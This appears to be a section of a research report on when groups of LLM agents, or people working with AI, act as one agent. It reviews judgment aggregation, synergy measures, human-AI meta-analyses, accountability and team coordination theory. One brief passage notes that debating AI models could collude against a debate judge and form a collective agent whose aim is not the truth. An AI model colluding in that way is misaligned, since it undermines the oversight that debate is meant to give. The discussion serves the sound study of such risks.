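The test was fairly lenient, because the network received the preferences of all 1,000 citizens and could set each country's A/B freely, and some choice of A/B values makes the formula fit any five pollution levels exactly. A low error therefore shows mainly that pollution depends on preferences in a regular way. A low error would be stronger evidence of national goals if each country's A/B could depend only on its own citizens' preferences, and if the one-agent model also predicted better than a model trained on the same interventions that made no use of goals.

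The simulated citizens were formulas that always computed their best response. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss how their test might apply to LLM agents but did not test any language models.

### Majority votes that contradict one another

A group will be hard to predict from one goal if its judgments conflict. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, show how a group's judgments can conflict even when every member is consistent. In their example, taken from legal scholarship, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and he broke it (q).

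| | p: valid contract | q: breach | p and q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The court accepts p and accepts q but rejects "p and q". The defendant is liable if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes directly on the verdict. An outsider who knows all the judges' opinions still cannot predict the ruling without knowing whether the court will vote on the premises or the verdict.

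Another of List and Pettit's examples shows a sharper conflict. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. A majority accepts each condition, but each employee rejects a different one and so votes against the sacrifice.

Such contradictions need not be rare. If three members judge p and q independently and accept each with probability 0.7, the judges' pattern appears when one member accepts both claims, one accepts only p and one accepts only q. The probability of this is

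6 × 0.49 × 0.21 × 0.21 ≈ 0.13

or about one case in eight. Copies of one model would contradict themselves less often, because they tend to give the same answers.

The questions may also come up at different times. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending, and a majority may well oppose that too. A group of LLM agents that votes on each decision as it arises could gradually make conflicting decisions in the same way over a long project.

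List and Pettit also prove that other procedures that share certain features with majority voting have the same problem. A group can avoid contradictions by letting its votes on the premises settle the conclusion, or by giving up one of the premises. Either way, it must sometimes overrule a majority. In the pay example, a group that followed its votes on the premises would make a sacrifice that all its members oppose.

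An assessor can test whether a group behaves as one agent by asking it connected questions on separate occasions and comparing the answers. Frequent contradictions count against treating the group as one agent. Consistent answers are weaker evidence in favour, because a group will also be consistent if one member answers every question.

### Measuring coordination from the group's record

A different approach looks for coordination in the record of what the members did, without assuming a goal. It relies on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide the information that two sources X₁ and X₂ carry about a target Y into four parts:

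I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Information is redundant if either of two sources provides it alone, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. Suppose two people each hold a card marked 0 or 1, and a prize is behind the left door if the cards match and behind the right door if they differ. If all combinations are equally likely, seeing one card doesn't help you find the prize, but seeing both tells you where it is. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave LLM agents a pair of such signals, and the agents worked out from the description how to combine them. Having both signals gave a bonus of 0.621 beyond their separate values, compared with an ideal of 0.693.

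In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents do not know how many others there are or what they guess. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they have to react differently from one another.

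Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 with each of three prompts. The first prompt explained only the game and a basic strategy. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as an engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess. One of the measures was

I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where Vₜ is the group's error in round t and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess. It is positive if the group's error now predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do when we add up their information. If the agents all carry the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times, so a group with a lot of redundancy can score below zero even when it also has synergy.

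Across all the groups, the scores were significantly higher than in data whose rounds Riedl had shuffled. But only about 3.5% of the groups scored significantly at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. A second measure, based on pairs of agents, was significant in about 32% of groups. These measures may reveal a tendency across hundreds of groups, but they are a poor way to judge a single group.

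The third prompt made the clearest difference. The guesses of three agents, taken together, helped to predict the group's next error only with this prompt. But the third agent's guesses added nothing to those of the most informative pair, and Riedl concludes that the agents had mainly aligned their reactions to the feedback they shared. The groups did not succeed significantly more often with this prompt than with the others. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better.

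Some results also depend on technical choices. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and removed simple trends over time, he found synergy on the pair measure with the first two prompts but not the third. When he instead subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that only follow the basic strategy, he found synergy only with the third. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not determine what to count as a part, which target and timescale to use, or how to measure redundancy.

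Four other models gave mixed results. Groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents solved 60 to 75% of the games, depending on the prompt, and groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B solved 5.5 to 14%. Qwen3 agents often reasoned in circles because they could not reconcile the feedback with their own guesses, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering. Groups of people can solve the game reliably by settling into different roles. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compared human and LLM groups in what appears to be the same game and found that the models kept switching and overreacted to feedback. It also found that the models coordinated differently from people even when they did as well.

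Synergy is also different from a group gain, and Riedl did not compare the groups with a single agent. Synergy does not show that a group has a goal either, since the two cards carry synergistic information but have no goal. Conversely, a company whose staff all carry out the director's decision may behave as one agent even though most of the information in their actions is redundant. The measures are more useful for finding out how members depend on one another than for deciding whether they form one agent.

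### Running the causal test on LLM agents

Suppose three LLM agents run a warehouse. One forecasts demand, one places orders and one negotiates with suppliers. The assessor suspects that together they keep costs as low as possible without letting the shelves run empty. She writes this down, raises the price of storage and predicts smaller, more frequent orders. She then tries other changes, such as a late delivery or a new supplier, and compares her predictions with a forecast that the agents' behaviour will stay the same and with a statistical forecast that ignores goals. If her predictions are clearly better across many changes, it is reasonable to treat the three as a single agent.

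She should tell only one agent about some of the changes. If she tells only the forecaster about the new storage price and the orders still shrink, the information has passed through the group and affected another member's decision. If the orders stay the same, the agents may each be following their own instructions, which happened to fit one goal under the old prices.

The group also needs time to settle after each change. The models that Jørgensen and colleagues use describe equilibria but not how agents reach them, and agents that keep adapting to one another may cycle without settling. LLM groups that swing back and forth, as many did in Riedl's game, would therefore be difficult to test this way.

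Sometimes a developer hopes that the group will fail the test. In one proposal for supervising AI systems, two models argue against each other so that a judge can find out which is right. This works only if the models really oppose each other, because if they collude, they may form a collective agent with an aim other than the truth. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like their proposition could help to rule this out, but the proposition covers only members with fixed policies, so it does not apply to debaters that adapt their strategies to each other.

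## Assessing groups that include people

To judge how well a person and an AI system work together, an assessor needs three scores on the same tasks: the person's alone, the AI system's alone, and the pair's. Many studies leave out the AI system's score, but a pair can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI system alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes experiments in which this happened on one task but not on another. People tried to recognise fake hotel reviews and to classify pictures of birds, either alone or with access to an AI system's answer.

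| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both together | Gain over the person | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

Compared only with people working alone, the pairs seem to have done best on the hotel reviews. But the people in those pairs would have scored 4 points more on that task if they had accepted every answer the AI system gave.

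Vaccaro and colleagues say there is "human augmentation" when the group does better than the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" when it does better than either the person or the AI system alone. Only synergy corresponds to a group gain. Augmentation still matters when the law or a safety rule requires a person to do the job, because the AI system alone is not an option.

Both tasks left room for synergy. If the person and the AI system made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The pairs came close to this limit on the birds but fell far short of it on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI system, while people who are bad at it overrule good advice and accept bad advice.

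The matched baseline must also cover people, so the person working alone should have the same documents, the usual tools and as much time as the person in the pair. The AI system working alone needs the pair's computing budget and instructions to finish the job, since a prompt written for an adviser may produce only advice. Hours of a person's time can't be converted into tokens, so the assessor should report working hours and computing use separately. Practice tasks should again decide whether the person or the AI system is better alone, because picking the higher score afterwards makes the pair look slightly worse than it is.

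### What the experiments show on average

The 2024 analysis combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each difference into a standard unit:

g = (average score of the pairs − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores

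with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, g = 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier ones. The table gives the average effects with 95% confidence intervals.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
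| Pair compared with the person | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both analyses, people working with AI do better on average than people working alone, but worse than the better of the two would do alone. The loss looks larger in the 2026 analysis, but the intervals overlap widely, and the estimate shrinks to −0.20 when eight outlying experiments are excluded.

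The 2026 estimate of the loss also rests on much less data than the estimate of the gain. Of 1,955 comparisons between a pair and a person, only 171 came from experiments that had also tested the AI system alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each step. A second agent, built on another company's model, found no wrong averages or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the experiments probably used models that developers have since replaced.

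Individual results varied so much that the averages are a poor guide to any particular pair. In the 2024 analysis, pairs usually beat both the person and the AI system when the person was better alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI system when it was better alone (g = −0.54). The person made the final decision in more than 95% of these pairs. If AI systems keep improving while people still make the final decisions, such losses may well become more common.

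The kind of task also mattered. Pairs showed a performance loss when they chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) but not when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19, with an interval that includes zero). A writer can leave the routine passages to the AI system, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI system each worked out a complete answer and the person then chose.

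This suggests giving the person and the AI system the parts of the task that each does better. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance, and their average effect of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, pairs that divided the work did better against both baselines. But Vaccaro and colleagues examined many characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons, so they treat this result as an idea for further experiments. Explanations from the AI system made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but were associated with larger gains over the person alone in the 2026 analysis.

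The 2024 analysis leaves out tasks that a person or an AI system cannot do alone, because it needed a score for each working alone. Such tasks would be the clearest cases of joint agency, and we have to rely on reports of individual projects for them.

### A port of half a million lines

In July 2026 Jarred Sumner published an account of porting Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript code. Porting means rewriting a program in another programming language or for another kind of computer. According to Sumner, the port covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with about 50 agent workflows and one supervising engineer.

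The engineer could not have done this alone in the time, because someone who wrote 1,000 lines every day would need almost a year and a half. The engineer cannot have checked the result line by line either, since reading for ten hours a day would have left less than a second for each line. Tests or other agents must therefore have done most of the checking.

It is harder to tell what the agents could not have done alone. The engineer may have decided what the new version had to do, noticed when several workflows made the same mistake and judged when the program was good enough. Measuring how much this contributed would require running the same workflows with the same budget but no engineer. One successful project cannot provide that comparison, so the port is strong evidence of augmentation but does not show whether there was a group gain.

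If the outcome is a new version of Bun that its maintainers have approved, the agents could not have produced it alone, however skilled they were. But they lacked permission rather than ability, like an agent that isn't allowed to read two hospitals' records.

A port also suits agents because the old program shows what the new one should do, and a test can run both and compare the results. Fifty workflows might be much slower at designing a program that nobody has written before. Sumner was also describing his own project, and the number of lines doesn't measure faults that appear months later. An independent assessor would want the logs, the costs, the failed attempts and a record of everything the engineer changed.

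### Adding collaborators to a shared workspace

In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University investigated whether several supervisors help an AI agent more than one does. They used 38 archaeology tasks. In each, the agent received data files and a question, such as in which century copper had its first peak, and had to submit an answer that the data supported. It worked alone or with one or two collaborators. The data specialist concentrated on the calculations, while the researcher concentrated on what the question meant and whether the evidence was good enough.

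The same language model, DeepSeek V3.2, played both the agent and these collaborators, with different instructions for each. The results are therefore evidence about LLM agents that imitate a human team, and real people might behave differently.

Some groups also had a shared memory. Before starting, they used it to record who knew what, who would do what and what evidence they needed. Some had approval rules, which required a particular member to agree before certain actions took effect. The agent alone scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the groups scored as follows.

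| Arrangement | Agent and data specialist | Agent and researcher | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added structure | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Shared memory only | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Approval rules only | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Without added structure, the group of three did worst, although its members exchanged more messages than the pairs did. On the copper question, for example, the data specialist's help was wasted. The specialist asked for broader evidence, but the agent didn't have to wait for it and answered the 9th century BCE, when the correct answer was the 35th century BCE. With shared memory and approval rules, the specialist's check came first, and the agent repeated its calculation before writing the answer.

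The rise from 0.63 to 0.76 is the clearest effect in the study. The full group's score of 0.76 is also higher than that of the agent alone, but this lead is much less certain because each score has a standard error of about 0.05 or more. The lead is also not a fair measure of group gain, because the full group sent 18 messages per session and took more actions than the single agent, which had no comparable extra budget. On a separate measure of how well the evidence supported the submitted answer, the full group scored slightly lower than the agent alone, at 0.23 against 0.28.

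### Conditions for joint activity

Research on people who work with machines gives three conditions for joint activity: each side can predict what the other will do, each can redirect the other, and both can rely on common ground, meaning knowledge and assumptions that they share and know they share. In the Carnegie Mellon study, shared memory supplied common ground, and approval rules allowed a collaborator to redirect the agent. The group of three did better with both additions than with either one alone, which suggests that the conditions support each other. But the researchers assigned the approvers when they tested approval rules alone and let the group choose them when it had both additions, so the way approvers were chosen may also have affected the result.

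A pair can meet one condition and fail another. The people who judged hotel reviews could overrule the AI system at any time but could not predict when it would be wrong. The engineer who supervised the Bun port may have known the agents' habits well, but would have had about 12 minutes in a ten-hour day to redirect each of the 50 workflows.

An assessor can test the conditions on a real job. To test prediction, the assessor asks the person to forecast which tasks the AI system will get wrong, then compares the forecast with the results. The AI system should also be able to predict the person, which the assessor can check by seeing whether it asks for approval at the points where the person wants a say. To test redirection, the assessor has the person change an instruction halfway through, then measures how soon the work changes and how much of the old plan survives. A well-founded objection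 from the AI system should also change what the person does. To test common ground, the assessor can ask each side separately what the goal is, which parts are complete and who is responsible for the rest. If each names the other as responsible for a part, probably nobody is working on it.

### Whether people feel joint control

People who act together often feel that they control the result jointly, and psychologists have studied whether people also feel this with a machine. *Sense of agency in joint action* (Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reviews two kinds of measure. Researchers can ask people how much control they felt. They can also ask how much time passed between an action and its effect, because people tend to perceive a shorter interval when they caused the effect deliberately (intentional binding).

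When two people act together, binding often occurs for the partner's actions as well as one's own. In the earlier experiments that Le Besnerais and colleagues review, binding disappeared when a computer or robot replaced the partner, even for the person's own actions. They conclude that the feeling of controlling one's own part in a joint action is tied to the feeling that the partner controls theirs. They find no support for the stronger theory of "we-agency", in which a sense of group control replaces the sense of individual control. In one experiment, people made the same movements at the same time and felt that they influenced each other, but their sense of individual control did not decrease.

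A newer experiment had a different result with a machine partner. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, worked with 46 students in 23 pairs. Each student held a motorised arm that moved a cursor on a screen, and used it to press one of two virtual buttons. A tone followed after 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds, and the student estimated the delay. When two partners shared a cursor, its position was

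cursor = (position 1 + position 2) / 2

and the arms let each partner feel the other's pull. The computer partner selected a button at random, never switched to the other one and pulled the student's hand along. The table gives the students' average rating of their own control, from −3 to +3, and their average estimate across the three delays.

| | Alone | With the computer | With another student |
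|---|---|---|---|
| Felt control | 2.6 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| Estimated delay | 495 ms | 488 ms | 518 ms |

The students felt very little control with the computer, but their estimates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how predictable the timing of an action is. The computer moved so regularly that students could tell when the button would go down. In the human pairs, students who felt in control gave shorter estimates than those who did not, and had usually led the movement.

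This computer partner was an extreme case because it could not adapt at all. An earlier experiment with a shared control device found stronger binding with a human partner than with a robot. That robot could give way to the person, which may have made the timing harder to predict. We do not yet know how people would feel with a machine that adapts as smoothly as a person.

Neither measure shows what a pair can do. All the students could press the buttons alone, so no pair had joint agency with respect to pressing a button, whatever the students felt. With the computer, the button went down even though the student felt almost no control. Le Besnerais and colleagues report that people overestimated their control in some experiments where the partners had complementary roles. Similarly, someone who corrects an AI system's verdicts on hotel reviews may feel she is improving them when she is making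 them worse. The three scores would reveal this mistake, which a questionnaire about control would miss.

### Who answers for the result

Nor does the feeling of control determine who should answer for a failure. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that for some groups of people and AI agents no satisfactory answer exists. They divide responsibility for an outcome into shares, one for each member, and set four conditions:

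1. Attributability: a member has a share only if its action affects the outcome.
2. Foreseeability: a member's share is no larger than the probability it could assign to the outcome, given its action and what it knew.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one member's share reaches a fixed minimum, so that responsibility is not spread too thinly to mean anything.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The conditions conflict in certain feedback loops that contain both people and AI agents. In a hospital, for instance, a program may recommend a treatment to a physician, whose decision then changes what the program recommends next. For each AI agent in such a loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the share of the agent's actions that its supervisor would not approve by the share of the information in the agent's beliefs that the supervisor lacks. Λ is the smallest of these products, and n is the number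 of members in the smallest loop. The argument has four steps.

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop. By attributability, nobody outside it can have a share in them.
2. Each member's prediction of such an outcome depends on choices that are partly hidden from it. Tibebu and Shemtaga infer that no member can assign the outcome a probability above 1 − Λ.
3. By foreseeability, no share can then exceed 1 − Λ, so all the shares together come to at most n(1 − Λ).
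4. Completeness requires them to come to 1, which is impossible if

Λ > 1 − 1/n

In a loop of three members, the limit is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, the shares add up to at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The conflict does not depend on non-vacuity, and it does not arise where work passes in one direction without a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 artificial groups, but they acknowledge that this shows only that the model is internally consistent. They did not measure Λ in any real group. In their invented hospital it is 0.175, far below the limit.

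A critic's best option is to drop foreseeability, at least as a numerical limit. Suppose a driver runs a red light, knowing there is a 5% chance of hitting someone, and hits a cyclist. Foreseeability limits his share of the responsibility to 5%. If nobody else contributed, completeness requires his share to be 100%, so the conditions conflict even though there is no AI system and no loop. Most people would hold the driver fully responsible, because he knew what kind of harm he was risking and could have stopped. Tibebu and Shemtaga prove that the conditions are compatible below the threshold, but they exclude such cases by assuming that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1.

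The second step of the argument also has a gap. It derives a limit on probability from how little each member knows about the others' choices, but people can expect a frequent outcome without knowing much about its causes. If a group of traders and trading programs loses money on 95 days out of 100, every trader can expect a loss tomorrow, however opaque the programs are. The theorem needs a further assumption to exclude such outcomes.

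Tibebu and Shemtaga consider weakening the conditions. If the shares of responsibility need to add up to only 0.9, the limit for a loop of three rises from 0.67 to 0.7, and a tenth of the responsibility may remain unassigned. If foreseeability is judged by the group's combined knowledge, they expect the conflict to return at a higher level of autonomy. They say the conflict disappears if attributability requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, but then a member could be responsible for something it did not affect.

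Dropping foreseeability does less harm, provided that we separate blame from the duty to answer. If an engineer has agreed in advance to answer for a program, we can fairly expect them to explain and repair a fault that nobody could have predicted, even though it would be unfair to blame them for it. Courts can already hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of a harm they caused together, so a victim need not wait for the exact shares to be worked out.

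The four conditions also allow AI agents to hold shares of responsibility, although an AI agent cannot compensate anyone. In a loop of one physician and two programs, a division that meets all four conditions could give most of the responsibility to the programs. A rule that a particular person or organisation answers for the whole outcome would serve a patient better.

The supervisor of the Bun port could not foresee every error in 535,496 lines, but any experienced engineer would expect some in a port that size. Whoever had the authority to delay the release can therefore reasonably be expected to answer for it. Before a group starts work, an assessor should ask who has agreed to answer for each kind of failure, and whether that person has enough time and authority to stop the group.

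## Designing a group that keeps acting together

A group of agents may stop acting together before they finish their task. One member may decide that the work is done or impossible, and stop without telling the others. In the 1990s, researchers worked out what a team needs to prevent this, and much of what they found applies to groups of LLM agents.

### Joint persistent goals

Drivers in ordinary traffic follow the same signs and rules, but *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) does not count this as teamwork. A convoy is different, because its drivers have decided to go somewhere together. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows how easily a convoy can fail. Driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that he has no idea where B lives, he has no reason to go on leading,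 and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. Even if A is considerate, he may drive on when B pulls over with engine trouble, thinking that B now knows the way.

The remedy starts from a single agent's commitment. An agent has a persistent goal p if it believes that p is not yet true, wants p to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, p is impossible, or its reason q for pursuing p no longer holds. Replacing "it believes" with "they all believe" isn't enough to define a persistent goal for a group, because one member may learn that p is impossible before the others do. That member can't rationally keep pursuing p, but the others don't yet know enough for the group to give it up.

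Levesque and colleagues therefore say that two agents have a joint persistent goal when three conditions hold:

1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true. Each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on.
2. They mutually believe that each of them wants p to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that p is true, that p is impossible or that q no longer holds, they mutually believe that each has at least a weak goal.

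A member has a weak goal if it is still pursuing p, or if it believes that p is true or impossible and wants both members to share that belief. In lecture slides on teamwork, Stone adds the case of a member who believes that p has become irrelevant and wants the team to know.

Each member is therefore individually committed to p and may not drop that commitment merely because they suspect the other has. A member who privately discovers that p is true or impossible also gains the goal of letting the other know, and keeps it until the other does. In the convoy, B has to signal when he recognises the road, and without a signal A assumes that B is still following.

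A developer can turn this into a rule for LLM agents without deciding whether the agents want anything. No agent may leave a task until it has told the others that the task is done, impossible or no longer needed, and they have acknowledged the message. If the second worker in the flood group finds that the insurer has destroyed its older claims, it must tell the checker, which would otherwise wait for them. If the education office cancels the report, the agent that reads the cancellation must tell the rest, or they will go on spending the budget.

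The rule spreads mistaken beliefs as well as correct ones. Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that an agent who thinks a goal is unachievable never changes its mind, but an LLM agent may call a task impossible after one failed search. A second member should therefore confirm that the task is impossible before the group gives up.

### Shared plans

A joint goal does not determine who does what. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, describe what the members also need, using the example of Kate and Dan, who are making dinner together. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. Their shared plan has these parts:

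- They mutually believe in a recipe, meaning a set of steps that would produce the dinner. It may still be incomplete.
- Each intends that they make the dinner, and that the other succeeds with his or her part.
- Kate has her own plan for the appetizer, Dan has his for the lasagna, and they have a smaller shared plan for the dessert.

Grosz and Kraus distinguish intending to do something from intending that something happen. When Kate and Dan cook dinner together, Kate intends to make the appetizer, so she has to work out how. She only intends that Dan make the lasagna, so she doesn't need to plan it or know his recipe, but she should not take the one pan he needs, and she may help if he gets stuck. The distinction suits distributed joint agency because a group can have a complete shared plan even if no member knows every step.

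Plans also change during the work. Kate may decide on mushroom puffs before she has found a recipe. If Dan can't make the lasagna, their plan becomes incomplete again and they have to revise it. Grosz and Kraus therefore require a group to agree in advance on how it will choose methods and assign parts. In the flood group, the shared file should record which worker has which school and how the group will reassign a school when a worker fails.

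### The coordinated attack problem

Levesque and colleagues assume that the members can always reach the mutual belief that ends their commitment. Halpern and Moses (1990) prove in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that, strictly speaking, this assumption fails when messages can get lost.

The two generals in this problem, like Hawke's, win only if they attack together. Hawke's generals cannot communicate, but these can, though only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will.

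General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it has arrived, so B sends a confirmation. B doesn't know whether the confirmation has arrived, and A won't attack without it. So A has to confirm the confirmation, and so on. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, such as "A knows that B knows", but common knowledge requires every level at once.

The proof that no number of messages is enough takes four steps.

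1. With no messages delivered, B knows nothing of the plan, so the generals cannot attack together.
2. Suppose that k delivered messages are not enough but k + 1 are. The general who sends the last message then attacks without knowing whether it has arrived.
3. The generals only ever attack together, so the other general must attack even if the last message is lost.
4. The last message was therefore unnecessary and k messages were enough after all, which contradicts step 2.

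The generals never attack, even when every message gets through. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that if messages can fail in this way, sending them never makes anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them.

The theorem still allows members to gain common knowledge from a shared clock. If they can all see the same clock, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Levesque and colleagues mention an expiry date as one way to end a joint commitment. If the members start with the same expiry date and their clocks agree, the commitment lapses for all of them at once without a message.

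### Why a high probability is usually enough

According to *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, the generals in the coordinated attack problem fail because they need common knowledge to coordinate and cannot obtain it. They need it only because they insist on being certain that they will attack together.

Suppose A decides to attack at dawn whatever happens, and sends three messengers by different routes. Each has a 10% chance of capture, and B attacks if at least one arrives. A attacks alone only if the enemy captures all three, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If a victory is worth 1 and a lone attack costs 100, the average value of the plan is

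0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100 = 0.899

so the attack is worth the risk. With two messengers the value would be 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the generals would do slightly better to stay in camp. The theorem still holds, because the risk never reaches zero, but a commander who refused every plan with a 1 in 1,000 risk would never fight.

The calculation assumes that the captures are independent, but if all three messengers have to cross the same bridge, one patrol may catch them all. Small risks also add up, so a group that makes 10,000 such decisions should expect about ten failures. That is acceptable if a failure means that two workers research the same school, but not if it means that one agent deletes the original records before another has copied them. For a step that nobody can undo, the designer should avoid the need for agreement, for example by having one agent copy the records, check the copy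 and only then delete the originals.

Many tasks don't require simultaneous action. Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of common knowledge for actions that only have to happen eventually, or within a certain time of each other, and groups can attain these weaker forms in many practical cases. In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) show by example that agents can act jointly without common belief, which researchers had for more than 25 years regarded as necessary. Grosz and Kraus also consider one of their own requirements too strong. Their theory requires an agent to believe that it can do whatever it intends to do, but they would prefer to require a minimum probability of success.

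### LLM groups as distributed systems

Engineers have long built systems of many computers that work on one task by exchanging messages. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, argue that LLM groups share four properties with these systems: each member sees only its own part of the situation, members communicate by messages, they work at the same time, and any of them can fail. But LLM agents write their messages in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous, instead of the fixed formats that computer networks use. They may also fail by delivering a plausible wrong answer, where a computer would often crash.

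Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computing, limits how much faster n workers can be than one. If a fraction f of the work can run in parallel, the speedup is at most

S(n) = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / n)

With five agents the limit is about 3.6 when f is 0.9, 1.7 when f is 0.5 and 1.2 when f is 0.2.

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested groups of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 on three programming projects, each with 20 parts. In one version 18 parts were independent, in another 10 formed a chain, and in a third 16 depended on one another. The researchers assigned the parts in the first experiment, and the agents chose their own in the second. The table gives medians across all runs.

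| | Researchers assigned the parts | Agents chose their own |
|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Slowest agent's lag behind the average in a round | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |

Groups with assigned parts sped up most when the parts were independent, as Amdahl's law predicts, though even then they mostly stayed below the law's upper limit. Groups that organised themselves were typically slower than a single agent. Their members edited the same file at the same time, overwrote finished work and started parts that depended on work not yet done. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without completing anything.

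In the experiment with assigned parts, groups whose parts depended on one another used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and were on average only 1.13 times as fast. In the experiment where groups organised themselves, larger teams used more tokens but were no faster.

Mieczkowski and colleagues describe the first arrangement as centralised, but no LLM coordinator took part. The researchers already knew how the parts depended on one another and divided them up themselves, so the group used no tokens on this. A real coordinator has to discover the dependencies, uses tokens to do so and may get them wrong. The experiments therefore show that a good plan made in advance is better than improvised negotiation, but not how much of this advantage an LLM coordinator would keep.

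### Choosing a structure

**Coordinator or equals.** A coordinator reduces the number of channels that can fail. A group of ten has 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 channels if everyone talks to everyone else, but only nine if everyone talks only to the coordinator. The coordinator can also make sure that no two agents change the same file. A group of equals is harder to stop by accident, since it can lose any member and continue. Speed is a poor reason to choose a group of equals, because self-organised groups fell furthest behind on the tasks with the most independent parts. A reasonable default is a coordinator that keeps its plan in a file the others can read, so that another member can take over if it fails.

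**Shared record or messages.** A shared record avoids much of the generals' problem. Halpern and Moses note that when processors share one memory, and their knowledge depends only on what is in it, whatever one knows is common knowledge among them. LLM agents don't quite meet this condition, because each copies part of the record into its context window and may keep using the copy after the record has changed. Agents should therefore reread an entry before changing it, and only one at a time should be able to write to it.

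Messages are better for urgent news and for information that only some members may see, but their purpose must be clear. In an example from *Agentifying Agentic AI*, someone wants to avoid a visitor and has an assistant agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should answer only if it already knows, but it might ask the visitor and reveal who wanted to know. Older languages for software agents, such as KQML and FIPA-ACL, had distinct message types for different requests and promises. A developer can label plain-English messages with similar types.

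**Fixed or changing roles.** When roles are fixed, everyone knows who is responsible for what, but one slow agent can hold up the rest. In the experiments with assigned parts, the slowest agent's median lag was 1.73 seconds when most parts were independent and 3.91 seconds when half of them formed a chain. Agents that could choose their parts took over unfinished work. As a compromise, each agent can claim a part for a limited time, such as an hour, after which any agent may take it. Conventional distributed systems give a slow job to a second machine as well and accept whichever result arrives first. With LLM agents this uses extra tokens, but if both agents finish, the group can compare their answers.

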